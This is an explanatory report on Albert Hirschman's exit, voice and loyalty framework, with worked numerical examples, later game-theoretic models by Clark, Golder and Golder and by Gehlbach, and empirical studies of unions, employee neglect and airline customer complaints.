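# Exit, voice and loyalty as checks on organizations and states

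## What are exit, voice and loyalty?

Exit, voice and loyalty are the three concepts in the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 framework for explaining how firms, organizations and states recover from decline. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes supplier, a worker quits, a citizen emigrates or an investor moves her money elsewhere. Voice means any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs instead of escaping it, from a private complaint to a manager to a mass demonstration. Loyalty is an attachment to an organization or country that makes a member slower to leave. Hirschman's book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, brought together exit, which had mostly been studied by economists, and voice, which had mostly been studied by political scientists. Neither group had paid much attention to the other's mechanism or to how the two interfere with each other.

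Hirschman had experienced exit himself when he fled Germany in 1933 at the age of 17. He wrote the book during a fellowship year at Stanford, and *Listen Closely*, by the historian Jeremy Adelman, traces it to three things on his mind at the time. One was the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, whose attack on the safety of a Chevrolet model had helped to bring about an American vehicle safety law in 1966. Another was a paper the French psychologist Serge Moscovici gave during Hirschman's stay, on how small groups, from the early Christians to the suffragists and the first Nazis, sway majorities. The third was Hirschman's own misjudgment of Nigeria, which he had visited in 1966 for a study of the World Bank's projects. His notes were full of farmers complaining about freight rates and merchants complaining about tax collectors, but he published a hopeful analysis, and civil war broke out soon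 afterwards.

### A railway that stayed bad

The book's opening puzzle also comes from Nigeria. The state railway carried peanuts and other freight from the north of the country to ports hundreds of miles away. Trains should have easily beaten trucks over that distance, but trucks were taking the business. Textbook economics predicts that once customers can go elsewhere, the managers of a failing service must improve it or go under. The railway instead stayed in business for years without improving.

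Hirschman argued that the trucks had made the railway's failings easier to live with. The managers had little to fear from lost freight revenue because the public treasury would cover it. An uproar from shippers with no other way to get a crop to the coast might have moved them to act. But the shippers who suffered most from late trains, and who would have complained most, had already hired trucks. This is one man's reading of one case, and nobody could observe the same railway in a Nigeria without trucks. It does show that a ready alternative does not necessarily make a bad supplier improve, which was enough to start the inquiry.

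Hirschman assumed that every firm, agency, party and government lapses from time to time into inefficiency or worse, simply because people grow careless when they can get away with it. Many of these lapses are repairable. Economists had tended not to worry about them, since in a competitive market a better firm takes over a worse one's customers and the economy as a whole loses little. Hirschman thought they should worry more, because a bankruptcy wastes skills and equipment and puts people out of work who could have done the job well after a timely correction. It may also be impossible to replace a school district or a state. He wanted to know what makes an organization recover from a repairable decline, a process he called recuperation. Adelman points out that this word and its relatives recur often in the book, although readers remember it for the three nouns of its title.

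### How exit works

In the simplest case, exit works in four steps: the quality of a product falls while its price stays the same, some customers notice and leave, the firm's revenue drops, and its managers look for the cause and fix it. The customers who leave don't need to want this result or explain to anyone why they left.

The last step in the chain can fail, and Hirschman described how with a "reaction function", which relates the size of the managers' response to the size of the revenue loss. In his account, a small loss produces no response because managers do not notice it or put it down to chance. A medium loss leads to a full recovery. A large loss leads to collapse because the firm runs out of money before any remedy can take effect.

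For example, a hypothetical bus company has 1,000 regular passengers who each pay $10 a week, so it takes in $10,000 a week. Its running costs are $9,000 a week however many people ride, and it has $20,000 in the bank. Its buses begin to run late because of a fault that would take ten weeks to repair and cost $5,000 beyond normal running costs. The managers treat any fall in revenue of less than 5 percent as noise. The outcome depends on how many passengers are alert enough to leave at once.

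| Passengers who leave | Weekly revenue | Weekly profit or loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $9,700 | $700 profit | Managers see nothing unusual; the buses stay late |
| 200 | $8,000 | $1,000 loss | Managers make the repair and have $5,000 left at the end |
| 600 | $4,000 | $5,000 loss | The money runs out within four weeks, before the repair is complete |

This company recuperates only if between 50 and 250 passengers leave. The managers do nothing if fewer leave, and if more leave, the ten weeks of losses plus the repair bill exceed the $20,000 in the bank.

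A firm therefore has the best chance of recovering when some of its customers are alert and others are inert. The alert ones leave, which warns the firm of a problem. The inert ones keep riding because they have not noticed or cannot be bothered, and their fares give the firm time to fix the problem. In Hirschman's account, a town made up entirely of watchful passengers would bankrupt its bus company over a fault that ten weeks' work could have fixed. Economists had usually supposed that competition works better the more watchful consumers are.

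### What voice adds

Voice was less familiar than exit to Hirschman's fellow economists, and he defined it broadly. It includes complaining to management, appealing to a higher authority such as an owner or a minister, and organizing a protest to win over public opinion. All of these aim to change what people are complaining about.

Voice conveys more information than exit. When 200 passengers stop riding, the managers of a bus company know that something is wrong but must guess whether it is the timetable, the fares or the drivers. A single letter from a passenger can give them the answer. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a follow-up essay to his book of the same title, first published in 1974, Hirschman (1980) contrasted the "rich and detailed" information in voice with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". He argued that the difference matters most when the producer is as uncertain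 as the customer. His example was day care for small children, which people had begun to demand before anyone knew how best to provide it. Staff learn almost nothing when parents merely withdraw a child, but parents who stay and argue help them work out what good care would be. *Taking Voice Seriously*, an article that looks back on the book after fifty years, makes a similar point about politics, that leaders can learn from voice where they have gone too far and what they need to do about it.

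But voice has drawbacks. It usually takes time and effort, and sometimes courage, while a customer can change brands in a moment. It often requires many people to act together, and each may prefer to leave the work to others, since she will enjoy the improved service whether or not she helped. Too much protest can also slow recovery, because managers who spend every day answering petitions and sitting through angry meetings have no time left for repairs. Hirschman compared the bus company's passengers to the citizens of a democracy, which may also do best with a mixture of active and passive citizens, or with citizens who are passive most of the time but can rouse themselves when something goes badly wrong.

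Hirschman later decided that he had exaggerated the burden of speaking up. The American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, reminded him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake. Working for a cause can be the closest they can get to seeing it succeed, and then the hours spent on it no longer feel like a burden. He expected this mainly where the public interest is at stake. For example, a food company will lose customers if its product loses its taste, but people will campaign if the product becomes a danger to health. He also conceded that someone who feels no attachment can still lose a lot by leaving. A manufacturer that has spent months training a supplier to make a special part loses that investment if it switches, so it has good reason to argue first.

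### Knowing what is wrong and having a reason to fix it

A check on the people who run an organization has to show them what is wrong and give them a reason to fix it. Hirschman did not give these two functions separate names. In this report, the information effect of exit or voice is what those in power learn from it about the fault, and the pressure effect is the loss it inflicts on them or threatens to inflict. Adelman draws nearly the same distinction when he writes that recovery depends on both the capacity and the incentive to listen.

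Managers can receive information without pressure, or pressure without information. When freight moved from rail to road, the loss showed in the Nigerian railway's accounts, and the managers almost certainly knew that shippers disliked late trains. But they had no reason to care, because the treasury made up the difference. The bus company would behave in the same way if the town council covered every deficit, whether it lost 200 passengers or 600. An anonymous suggestion box also provides plenty of information but puts no pressure on managers. A firm faces pressure without information when its sales collapse and its desperate managers cannot discover why.

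Exit tends to give the people in charge little information, but it tends to put strong pressure on them if they depend on the money the leavers used to pay. Voice usually provides good information, but the pressure it creates varies enormously. A complaint from someone who can do nothing further carries little weight compared with one from a voter in a close election or a customer who buys a tenth of the firm's output. Later writers used game theory to study what gives voice its weight.

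### How easy exit drains voice

Hirschman's most original claim was that exit, which puts pressure on an organization, often competes with voice, which gives it information. Members who can leave easily have less need to complain, and those who leave generally stop complaining. Voice is also a skill that people learn by finding out what works and which allies they can count on, and they never learn it where leaving is always easier.

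The effect is worse than the loss of numbers alone, because the first people to leave are often those most likely to complain. Hirschman's example was a declining public school in a town with good private schools. The parents who care most about education withdraw their children first. They are also the ones who would have gone to the meetings, noticed the weak mathematics teaching and pestered the school board about it. Those who remain care less or cannot pay the fees. The school loses its best critics when it most needs them, declines further, and drives out the next most demanding parents.

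When quality falls and a better but more expensive alternative is available, the most demanding customers leave first. A price rise has the opposite effect, so a shop that raises the price of coffee first loses the customers who hardly cared for it, while the devoted drinkers pay more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that school quality is scored from 0 to 10, and that one family would pay $2,500 a year for each extra point and another would pay $500. The private school scores 9 and charges $6,000. While the public school scores 8, moving is worth only $2,500 to the first family, and both families stay. If the public school falls to 6, moving is worth $7,500 to the first family, which is more than the fee, so that family leaves. Moving is worth only $1,500 to the second family, which would stay even if the public school fell to 0.

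Hirschman concluded from this that exit tends to widen the gap between the best services and the rest. Customers of the best school or the safest neighborhood have nowhere better to go, so they stay and fight when quality slips. Elsewhere, the people most likely to fight keep leaving for something better. The best services therefore tend to have vigorous defenders, while those in the middle and at the bottom have few.

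The public school is also under little pressure from losing pupils if its budget comes from taxes and does not fall in proportion to enrolment. Its head may find the job easier once the parents who used to complain have left. Hirschman used the term "lazy monopolies" for suppliers whose managers welcome a little competition because it relieves them of their most troublesome customers. Such a supplier might provide better service if its customers had no alternative at all. Hirschman's school example was a theoretical argument and he did not count families, so it does not show how often the spiral occurs in practice. The argument depends on three conditions: the people who leave must be those who would otherwise have complained, the organization must be more sensitive to their complaints than to their departure, and the alternative must be good enough to tempt them but too expensive for most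 of the others.

*Taking Voice Seriously* develops the converse claim, that people who cannot leave are more likely to join together and protest. This cannot be true everywhere, since many people who cannot leave suffer in silence. After emigration and protest grew together in East Germany in 1989, Hirschman came to doubt that exit and voice always work against each other.

Competition can also fail as a check when bad companies swap dissatisfied customers. Suppose that the town has two bus companies and that both run late. Every week 200 dissatisfied passengers leave the first for the second, and another 200 switch the other way. Both companies still take in $10,000, so neither set of managers sees a fall in revenue. The passengers keep switching, whereas they might have protested if the town had only one company. As Hirschman noted, exit in this case does not even show managers that people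 are unhappy. His book discusses this possibility under the heading of competition as collusive behavior, because the rivals are as safe from correction as if they had agreed not to compete.

### What loyalty does

In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps the demanding parents at the public school long enough for them to be of use. An attached member tolerates a decline that would drive an indifferent one away. While she stays, she has a strong motive to speak up, because she cares what happens to the organization and can bear to stay only if she thinks it can improve. Loyalty in this sense delays exit without ruling it out, and it involves a calculation, or at least a hope, that someone will act.

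The delay also lets members threaten to leave. A member who leaves as soon as it suits her makes no threat first, and one who cannot leave has no credible threat to make. A long-standing party member can put pressure on the leadership by saying she will resign if it adopts a certain policy, because she would clearly rather stay but is able to go. A boycott works similarly. Customers stop buying for a time and say what would bring them back, which combines the pressure of exit with the information in voice.

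Loyalty is most useful where it seems least reasonable, among organizations that closely resemble one another. A member of one of two nearly identical clubs can easily switch, so without some irrational fondness for her own club, she will leave at the first disappointment without complaining to either. When the alternative is distant or very different, such as another country with another language, people hesitate to leave anyway, so loyalty is less needed to keep them.

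Loyalty has proved the hardest of the three concepts to define. Adelman calls it the weakest leg of the tripod and describes it as a default setting more than an active choice. That is a fair description of people who stay and say nothing, but such people may have no attachment at all. Whether to leave and whether to speak are separate decisions. A person can resign with a furious public letter or without a word. She can stay and protest, or stay in silence because she is content, frightened or has accepted things as they are. Staying in silence is therefore not the same as loyalty, and an outsider who only counts how many people stay will find it hard to tell those who are loyal from those who are trapped.

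Genuine loyalty can also fail as a check. Hirschman discussed the American officials who privately opposed escalating the war in Vietnam but stayed in government, each believing that things would be worse without him. Their colleagues treated them as the accepted doubters, whose objections were predictable and easy to discount. The worse the policy became, the more important it seemed to each of them to stay. Since nobody expected them to resign, they had given up the threat that might have made others listen, and their colleagues could ignore them without consequence.

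Organizations can also create something that resembles loyalty, for example by requiring a large fee, a long apprenticeship or a harsh initiation to join. People who have sacrificed a lot to get in do not like to admit that joining was a mistake, and Hirschman drew on psychologists' findings that a severe initiation makes members think better of a group. He expected such members to be slow to notice a decline. They would use voice late, but might then use it more fiercely because they want what they sacrificed for.

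The other way is to punish leaving. The penalty may be the loss of a pension or of one's friends and family, and in a criminal gang or a totalitarian party it may be death. High penalties keep people in, but they also make it dangerous to talk about leaving, so members cannot use the threat of exit to back up a complaint. If the leaders also punish criticism, they lose the information that voice provides as well as the pressure of exit. Members stay and keep quiet, and the leaders cannot tell whether anything is wrong.

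## When does a complaint or a threat to leave change what those in power do?

The managers of Hirschman's bus company let their buses run late through carelessness, and they would have fixed the problem if someone had alerted them in time. But a government that doubles a tax does so on purpose and knows who dislikes it. It learns nothing new from complaints, so they can change its policy only if ignoring them would cause it a loss. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) worked out when that loss is enough. They rewrote Hirschman's framework as a game, meaning a list of who moves when and what each player gets from every possible ending. Because the government in their game already knows what it has done, the game isolates the pressure effect of exit and voice from their information effect.

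### The game

The game starts just after a government has taken something, such as money, a civil right or a public service, from a citizen or a group of citizens who act as one. Clark and colleagues give it a value of 1 and measure everything else against it. The citizen can leave, protest or stay silently. If she protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying.

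Clark and colleagues use "loyalty" to mean staying silently. Their citizen does this because she is powerless to do anything else, not out of attachment. They also define exit broadly, to include voting against the government, moving savings out of its reach, working less, and sending a child to a private school.

Three quantities decide how the game ends:

- E is the value to the citizen of leaving, compared with staying silently on the new terms, which counts as 0. If E is above 0, she has a credible exit threat. A skilled worker who can easily change careers has a higher E than an unskilled one.
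- c is the cost of voice, which is always above 0. It may be a lost afternoon or a prison sentence.
- L is what the government gains by keeping her, such as her vote, her future taxes or the legitimacy that her support lends it. If L is above 1, the government values keeping her more than what it took, and is therefore a dependent government. Otherwise it is autonomous.

A government can depend on one group and be autonomous from another. The payoffs are as follows.

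| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silently | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and the government gives the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

We can solve this game by working backward from the last decision, because each player anticipates the other's choices. At the last step, the citizen has already protested and can't recover the cost, so she leaves if E is above 0 and stays if it is not. The government can foresee which she will do. If she will stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her. If she will leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is above 1. At the first step, the citizen protests only if she expects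 to win and if winning, minus the cost of protest, is worth at least as much to her as leaving.

Suppose the citizen is an engineer, with E = 0.3, c = 0.2 and L = 1.5. If the government ignored her protest, she would leave, because leaving would give her 0.1 and staying would give her −0.2. The government would then get 1, but it would get 1.5 by giving way, so it gives way. She therefore protests, because protesting gives her 0.8, while leaving at once would give her 0.3 and staying silent would give her 0.

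Now suppose the government values keeping her less, so L is only 0.6. It would rather have the benefit, worth 1, than keep her. If she protested, it would ignore her and she would still leave, ending up with 0.1 because protesting takes 0.2 from her payoff. She therefore leaves at once and gets 0.3.

In the third case, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5 again, but the engineer has a sick parent and cannot easily move, so E is −0.1. The government knows she will stay whatever it does, so it would ignore a complaint and keep both the benefit and the engineer, for a total of 2.5. She therefore stays silently and gets 0. Being more valuable to the government would not help her. If L were 100, the government would have 101 by ignoring her and 100 by giving way.

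Voice therefore works in this game only if the government depends on the citizen and she can credibly leave. Clark and colleagues think Hirschman had this backward when he wrote that people often decide whether to leave by judging how well voice is likely to work. In their view, voice works only because she might leave. They add that being able to leave is not enough, since the autonomous government in the second case lets her go without regret.

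Even when both conditions hold, the citizen may not protest. If c rises to 0.8 in the first case, a successful protest is worth only 0.2 to her, so she leaves, which is worth 0.3. Clark and colleagues see the same choice when rich people leave a repressive country, or when wealthy parents pay for a private school although they could have forced the public one to improve.

This makes it hard to judge a government from its citizens' behavior. If people stay and say nothing after a loss, an observer can infer that they have no good way out, but can't tell whether the government needs them. Clark and colleagues cite East Germany, whose government looked secure and independent of its people until they found a way to leave.

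A government may be wrong to give way, because the benefit may be an unfair privilege, such as a tax exemption for one industry. The same two conditions would protect that privilege just as well as a civil right.

### Why the powerful rarely need to speak

A government that expects to give the benefit back has no reason to take it. Clark and colleagues therefore add an earlier move to the game, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. If it does not, the citizen keeps the benefit, worth 1, and the government gets L. They also count the trouble a protest causes the government, and assume that E is below 1, since otherwise the citizen would leave however well the government treated her.

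If a protest reduces the government's payoff by 0.1, then in the first case a government that took the benefit would face a protest, give way and end up with 1.4. It would get 1.5 by not taking the benefit, so it doesn't take it. In the second case it takes the benefit, because it gets 1 even after losing her and would otherwise get only 0.6. In the third it also takes the benefit, because it gets 2.5 instead of 1.5. A government therefore restrains itself only toward people it depends on who can also leave, and those people never have to protest.

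Punishing protest more harshly does not change the government's choice in the first case. If c rises from 0.2 to 0.8, or even to 5, the engineer will leave instead of protesting. The government would then have 1, which is still less than the 1.5 it has by leaving her alone. Monitoring that only made protest riskier would therefore not give it a reason to act against her. It would have to lower E, for example by closing the border or seizing passports, or need her less. Oil revenue can reduce a government's need for its citizens, and machines that do their work might do the same.

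Clark and colleagues illustrate quiet power with the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family reported in the late 1990s to control 40 percent of the country's stock market. Their motto translates as "To be, not to be seen." On this account, a Swedish government does not need to hear from the Wallenbergs before deciding how to tax invested capital, because it knows they could move theirs abroad. Clark and colleagues also quote Margaret Thatcher's remark that being powerful is like being a lady, in that anyone who has to tell people she is, isn't. They agree that the powerful seldom need to speak. But the truly weak in their game also say nothing, so they reject the idea that speaking is a sign of weakness.

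If they are right, researchers who measure influence by counting protests or lobbyists' visits will miss the people who have most of it. But a claim about power that leaves no trace is hard to test. Clark and colleagues suggest that the American government rescued banks faster than car manufacturers in 2008 partly because finance could more credibly leave. But a collapse of the banks would also have brought down firms in every other industry, which was reason enough to act quickly even if the banks could not leave.

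### When nobody is sure who can leave

So far each side has known everything about the other. In the third case, the engineer loses because the government knows about her sick parent. Suppose instead that the government faces protesters it depends on, with L at 1.5, and cannot tell whether they would leave. If it gives way, it has 1.5. If it ignores them, it has 1 if they leave and 2.5 if they stay. Giving way is better if the chance that they would leave is more than two in three. If L were 4, a chance of more than one in four would be enough.

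People who cannot leave can therefore win by protesting alongside people who can, or by seeming able to leave themselves. Clark and colleagues advise them not to do anything that would reveal that they cannot leave, so the engineer would be wise not to mention her parent. Hiding this no longer works if a government can look up each protester's debts, family ties and job prospects.

By contrast, a government can lose people it wants to keep when they are unsure whether it depends on them. Suppose the engineer in the first case does not know whether the government depends on her. Protest gets her 0.8 if it does and 0.1 if it does not. She will protest only if she thinks the chance that it depends on her is at least 29 percent. Otherwise she leaves, even if the government would have given way to keep her. The burden of using voice, c, matters more here. If c rises to 0.6, she needs to be about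 86 percent sure before she will protest, so repression leads more would-be protesters to emigrate instead.

This uncertainty also explains why governments sometimes ignore protests, which could not happen in the original game. Clark and colleagues conclude that much everyday protest comes from people who wrongly believe that the government values them, or that they can convince it they would leave. This bleak conclusion follows in part from leaving out the information effect. A villager who judges her power correctly may still report a broken bridge to an official who wants it fixed.

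### Voice as a share in the decision

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach had already published a different game in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006). In it, voice means organizing to bargain with leaders, so that members share in a decision instead of protesting against one already made. The two sides divide something worth 1. If the members leave, they get qC and the leaders get qL. These add up to less than 1, so some division always leaves both sides better off than if the members left.

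Leaders make members who have not organized a take-it-or-leave-it offer of exactly qC, the members' exit value, which is just enough to keep them. Members who organize give up w. Each side then receives its exit value (qC for members, qL for leaders), and they split the remainder equally. Organizing is worthwhile for members if w is less than their half of the remainder, which is (1 − qC − qL)/2.

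For example, let qC be 0.3, qL be 0.1 and w be 0.25. Unorganized members get 0.3. If they organize, they get 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.6, which makes 0.6. Organizing uses up w, which leaves them 0.35, so they organize. Now suppose leaving becomes more attractive and qC rises to 0.5. The leaders must offer 0.5 to keep even unorganized members. Organizing would raise this to 0.7, but only 0.45 would be left after subtracting w, so the members don't organize. They are quieter than before even though they are better off, with 0.5 instead of 0.35.

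Gehlbach shows that a better exit option gives members more power when they bargain but less reason to start bargaining. This reconciles Hirschman's fear that easy exit reduces voice with others' observation that the people who can most easily leave tend to get their way.

The leaders' exit value (qL), meaning how well off they would be if members left, also matters. If they would hardly miss the members, qL is high and there is little to bargain over. Gehlbach suggests this is one reason many Russian workers in the 1990s put up with months of unpaid wages. The worst offenders were often employers who dominated the local labor market and did not fear losing workers, so workers could expect to gain little by organizing.

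In the game, leaders always gain from making it harder to organize, because they keep more when they don't have to bargain. Restricting exit is riskier because it can lead members to organize. In the example, when qC is 0.5, the members are unorganized and the leaders keep 0.5. If the leaders close the border and qC falls to 0.3, the members organize and take 0.6, leaving the leaders with 0.4, less than they kept with the border open. If the leaders also ban meetings and push w above 0.3, the members give up organizing and the leaders keep 0.7. Gehlbach notes that dictators often let people emigrate while cracking down on dissent at home.

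Loyalty can leave members worse off in this game. If it makes leaving painful, as it does for a union member who would feel like a traitor if she quit, it lowers qC just as a closed border does. This may lead members to organize, but they end up with 0.35 instead of the 0.5 they would have had. If loyalty instead makes members more willing to do the work of organizing, as it does for one who enjoys going to meetings, it lowers w and can leave them better off.

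Gehlbach's leaders gain by making voice harder to use, while the government in the game of Clark and colleagues gains nothing from doing so. This is mainly because their government must take the whole benefit or none of it, whereas Gehlbach's leaders can take any share. A government that could take part of the engineer's benefit would take almost 0.7 of it and leave her slightly more than the 0.3 she could get by leaving, so she would have no reason to go. Taxes, wages and many public services can be cut a little at a time, so in practice a credible exit threat sets a minimum below which those in power cannot push people, but it does not protect everything people have. To get more than the minimum, they usually need voice, so how hard it is to use matters a great deal.

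### People who cannot leave

Neither game models how people come to act as a group. Clark and colleagues treat a group as a single citizen, and Gehlbach assumes that people will organize whenever they would be better off organized. Decades earlier, in *Review Article* (1974), the political philosopher Brian Barry had objected that Hirschman wrote as if voice would appear because it was needed.

Suppose a city cuts a service worth $100 a year to each of 10,000 residents. A campaign to restore it would cost each participant $20 in time and bus fares, and each extra participant raises the chance of success by one in a thousand. A resident who takes part therefore spends $20 for an expected benefit of 10 cents. If everyone reasons this way, nobody campaigns, although a successful campaign would leave each of them $80 better off. A resident who moves away does not face this problem, because she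 gets the benefits of moving whatever her neighbors do.

Barry's objection applies more to some kinds of voice than to others. Dowding and John's *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* distinguishes private complaint, voting and collective action. A patient who complains about her own treatment may get it corrected for herself, so she has no reason to wait for others. The problem is most serious for protest, the kind of voice that governments most fear. Hirschman came to stress the enjoyment of taking part, which helps to explain why some people march, but not why people who stayed at home last year march this year.

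In *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), the political scientist Leonard Schoppa argues that a lack of exit can move people from staying home to protesting together. A protest by a few people fails and leaves them much worse off, while a protest by many can succeed with little harm to each. People therefore stay home when they expect others to stay home, and join when they expect many others to join. Schoppa gives the example of a dictator considering a fivefold increase in the price of water. Nobody can do without water or find a cheaper supply nearby, so everyone would suffer at once and know that the others were suffering too. Lack of exit also makes joint protest easier over time, because people who stay in the same neighborhoods and workplaces for years come to know and trust one another.

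Schoppa also brings back the information effect. The dictator does not know how much people will bear. He may double the price of water, then triple it, and back down when he sees the first meetings. Even a greedy ruler wants to know if his taxes are forcing farmers to eat next year's seed, because he hopes to tax next year's harvest. An elected government has even more reason to want people to prosper. In these situations, a protest can change policy long before it is large enough to overthrow the government.

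Schoppa concludes that those in power respond best when leaving is either very easy or almost impossible. In the wide range between, leaving is too hard for most people, but enough can still leave that the rest do not organize. A town with three mediocre schools might be in this position. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) finds a similar pattern in a formal model of federations, though for a different reason. A moderately good option to secede lets a member government avoid punishment for breaking the union's rules, which makes the union work worse. In the model, the option made the union work better only when seceding was better than membership.

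Schoppa derived his curves from theory and calls for experiments and field studies to test them. His argument is better at explaining why people gather than why a hostile ruler gives way to them. He accepts that protesters facing a ruler who knows everything and shares none of their interests would still need a threat, such as rebellion or defeat at the next election.

Clark and colleagues' model largely leaves out the pressure that rebellion can put on a government. It assumes that a protest harms the government equally whether or not it gives way, so the harm cannot affect its decision. That is reasonable for a single march, which has already blocked traffic by the time ministers discuss it. But a strike or an uprising can continue until one side yields, so the government may be able to prevent further harm by giving way.

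The outcome of the third case changes if protest inflicts continuing losses. The engineer and her colleagues cannot leave, so E is −0.1, but they can strike, and the government would lose 1.3 by ignoring the strike. It would end up with 1.2 if it ignored them and 1.5 if it gave way, so it gives way. The value of L does not affect this result. People who cannot leave will win whenever the government would lose more by ignoring them than the benefit is worth, provided they can hold out long enough.

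Strikes can be reconciled with the original game, because strikers withdraw their work, which Clark and colleagues would count as exit, and this hurts only a government or employer that needs the work. But if every protest that inflicts a lasting loss counts as exit, then voice without exit is powerless by definition, which makes their result less interesting. Armed revolt can't be reconciled with the game in this way, because rebels who seize a city can hurt a ruler who has no use for their work, taxes or votes.

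### Exit for people without a voice

Many people who cannot leave never organize at all. The political theorist Mark Warren proposed making exit easier for them. In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), he argued that rights and capacities for exit should be as central to democracy as votes and voice. Warren acknowledges why democratic theorists have generally distrusted exit. A worker who breaks ranks weakens her union, and a rich family that stops using public services may stop supporting them. Few people can escape the state's monopoly on force, so theorists have also concentrated on giving everyone a say in how the state uses it.

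But the larger a society is, the harder it is for anyone to be heard, and those who are heard tend to have the most education, time and organization. Exit requires only one person's decision. Warren therefore wants governments to give people the means to use exit options they already have on paper, which he calls enabled exit. *Exit, Voice, and Democracy* (2011), a blog post about his article, gives the example of an employee with an abusive boss. She is legally free to quit, but she can afford to only if other jobs are plentiful or she can live on unemployment benefits or a guaranteed income in the meantime.

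In the game, enabled exit might raise her E from −0.1 to 0.3. If her employer depends on her, this moves her from the third case to the first. She may not need to complain, because an employer who knows she can leave has a reason to treat her well from the start. Warren expects exit to encourage voice as well, since people in charge will want to consult those who might otherwise leave.

Making it easier to leave does not increase what a provider loses when someone does. Schoppa points out that a health care provider hardly suffers when one patient leaves and another takes her place, just as two bus companies hardly suffer when they swap dissatisfied passengers. He also doubts that vouchers for schools or hospitals would create much competition, because most families have only a few nearby. A modest increase in choice could then move people into the middle zone he describes, where they have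 too little choice to discipline a provider but enough to keep them from organizing.

Exit is harder to use as a check on the state itself. *Exit, Voice, and Democracy* criticizes Warren for relying on the state to make exit possible while treating exit from the state mostly as free riding, as when owners of capital move it abroad and leave others to pay for public services. A government that pays people an income can also stop paying it, so enabled exit is a better check on employers and schools than on the government that funds it. Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, looks to federalism instead. He argues that if citizens can leave a legal order that they believe nobody could justify to them, the pressure on it to change its laws is sometimes more effective than public deliberation.

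Warren's argument is strongest for someone who can leave on her own and whom the other side would miss, such as an isolated employee in a busy labor market. Schoppa's is strongest for things that nobody can escape alone, such as the water supply or the criminal law, but it does not show that people would gain from losing the exits they have. In Gehlbach's example, people with a worse exit option organized more and still ended up worse off. That example assumes that all members are alike, but they differ in Hirschman's declining school. There, if the parents who can afford to leave stay, they speak up for the families who cannot, and those families gain.

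## How do exit and voice work inside firms and other organizations?

Employees, customers, shareholders and users of online services can all leave or complain, but they differ in what they can withhold. Employees can withhold their work, and customers can withhold their money. Shareholders can sell only if somebody else buys their shares. Users of a free website may have little to withhold that its owner would miss.

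### Employees and unions

A worker who dislikes the fumes in a workshop has good reason to keep quiet. Better ventilation would benefit everyone there, but her manager may mark her alone as a troublemaker. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that a union helps because it shares the work of complaining among its members and makes it harder to punish any one of them. They called this the "collective voice" side of unions and contrasted it with the "monopoly" side, a union's power to raise its members' wages.

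They also thought that employers learn different things from unions than from resignations. The workers most likely to quit are young and mobile, so an employer who looks only at resignations learns what young people want. Union leaders need the support of the typical member, who is older, plans to stay, and may care more about pensions and fair rules for layoffs.

If voice takes the place of exit, union members should quit less often. Higher union wages could produce the same pattern, so Freeman and Medoff compared union and nonunion workers on the same pay. The union members still quit less and stayed longer, although they reported being less satisfied with their jobs. Freeman and Medoff suggested this was because unions encourage members to notice faults and raise them in bargaining.

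Union workers may quit less often for reasons other than voice. People who want a job for life may seek out union jobs, and seniority rules give workers in those jobs a reason to stay. In *Employee Voice, Human Resource Practices, and Quit Rates* (2002), Rosemary Batt, Alexander Colvin and Jeffrey Keefe tried to separate voice from some of these other influences, using a 1998 survey of American telecommunications workplaces. Unionized workplaces had lower quit rates even after the researchers adjusted for pay and many other personnel practices. Grievance procedures that managers had set up in nonunion workplaces made no clear difference to quit rates.

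A change in Finnish law provided a stronger test by giving workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right, from 1991, to representatives on company boards or advisory councils. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared these firms with smaller ones that the law did not cover. Productivity rose slightly in the covered firms, but their workers were no less likely to quit. Interviews and surveys suggested that the representatives mainly helped workers and managers share information and added little to workers' power. Voice may therefore help a firm run better without giving its workers much more reason to stay. Unions may reduce quitting because they can also threaten a strike, though the Finnish study did not test this.

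### Neglect

Many unhappy employees stay and don't complain, but arrive late, call in sick, make more mistakes and do the minimum. In 1982, the psychologist Caryl Rusbult and two colleagues added "neglect" to Hirschman's list of responses after seeing similar behavior in failing romances, where one partner let the relationship deteriorate. Dan Farrell applied the idea to work the following year, in *Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect as Responses to Job Dissatisfaction*. In this scheme, neglect is passive, like patient waiting, but it makes things worse.

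Researchers needed the extra category because an employee depends on her boss in a way that a shopper does not depend on a shop. She needs the wage, and her manager may treat a complaint as disloyalty. If she can't afford to quit and doesn't dare to speak, she can still put less effort into the job. Clark and colleagues would count this as a form of exit, and it does put pressure on an employer because output falls. But it conveys hardly any information. A manager who sees only late deliveries may decide that the staff are lazy and watch them more closely, without addressing the reason for their discontent.

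### Customers who complain in public

Hirschman expected customers to complain more where they have few alternatives. In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (2021), the economists Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb and Mara Lederman give another reason to expect this, based on what a customer is worth to the firm. They treat a complaint as part of an unwritten bargain in which the customer tells the firm about a failure instead of leaving, and the firm makes it up to her to keep her business. The firm will do this only if her future business is worth more than the remedy costs.

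Suppose a passenger whose flight was late would normally take 12 more flights with the airline, and a voucher to placate her costs $50. On a competitive route, where the airline makes $3 profit on each of her flights, keeping her is worth only $36, so it will let her go. On a route it dominates, the airline might make $30 a flight. Keeping her is then worth $360, so it sends the voucher. A passenger who understands this won't bother to complain on the competitive route.

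Gans and colleagues tested the idea by combining records of flight delays with more than four million tweets sent to or about major American airlines between 2012 and 2014. People tweeted more when flights ran late, and the increase was larger in places where the airline operated a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers from those places.

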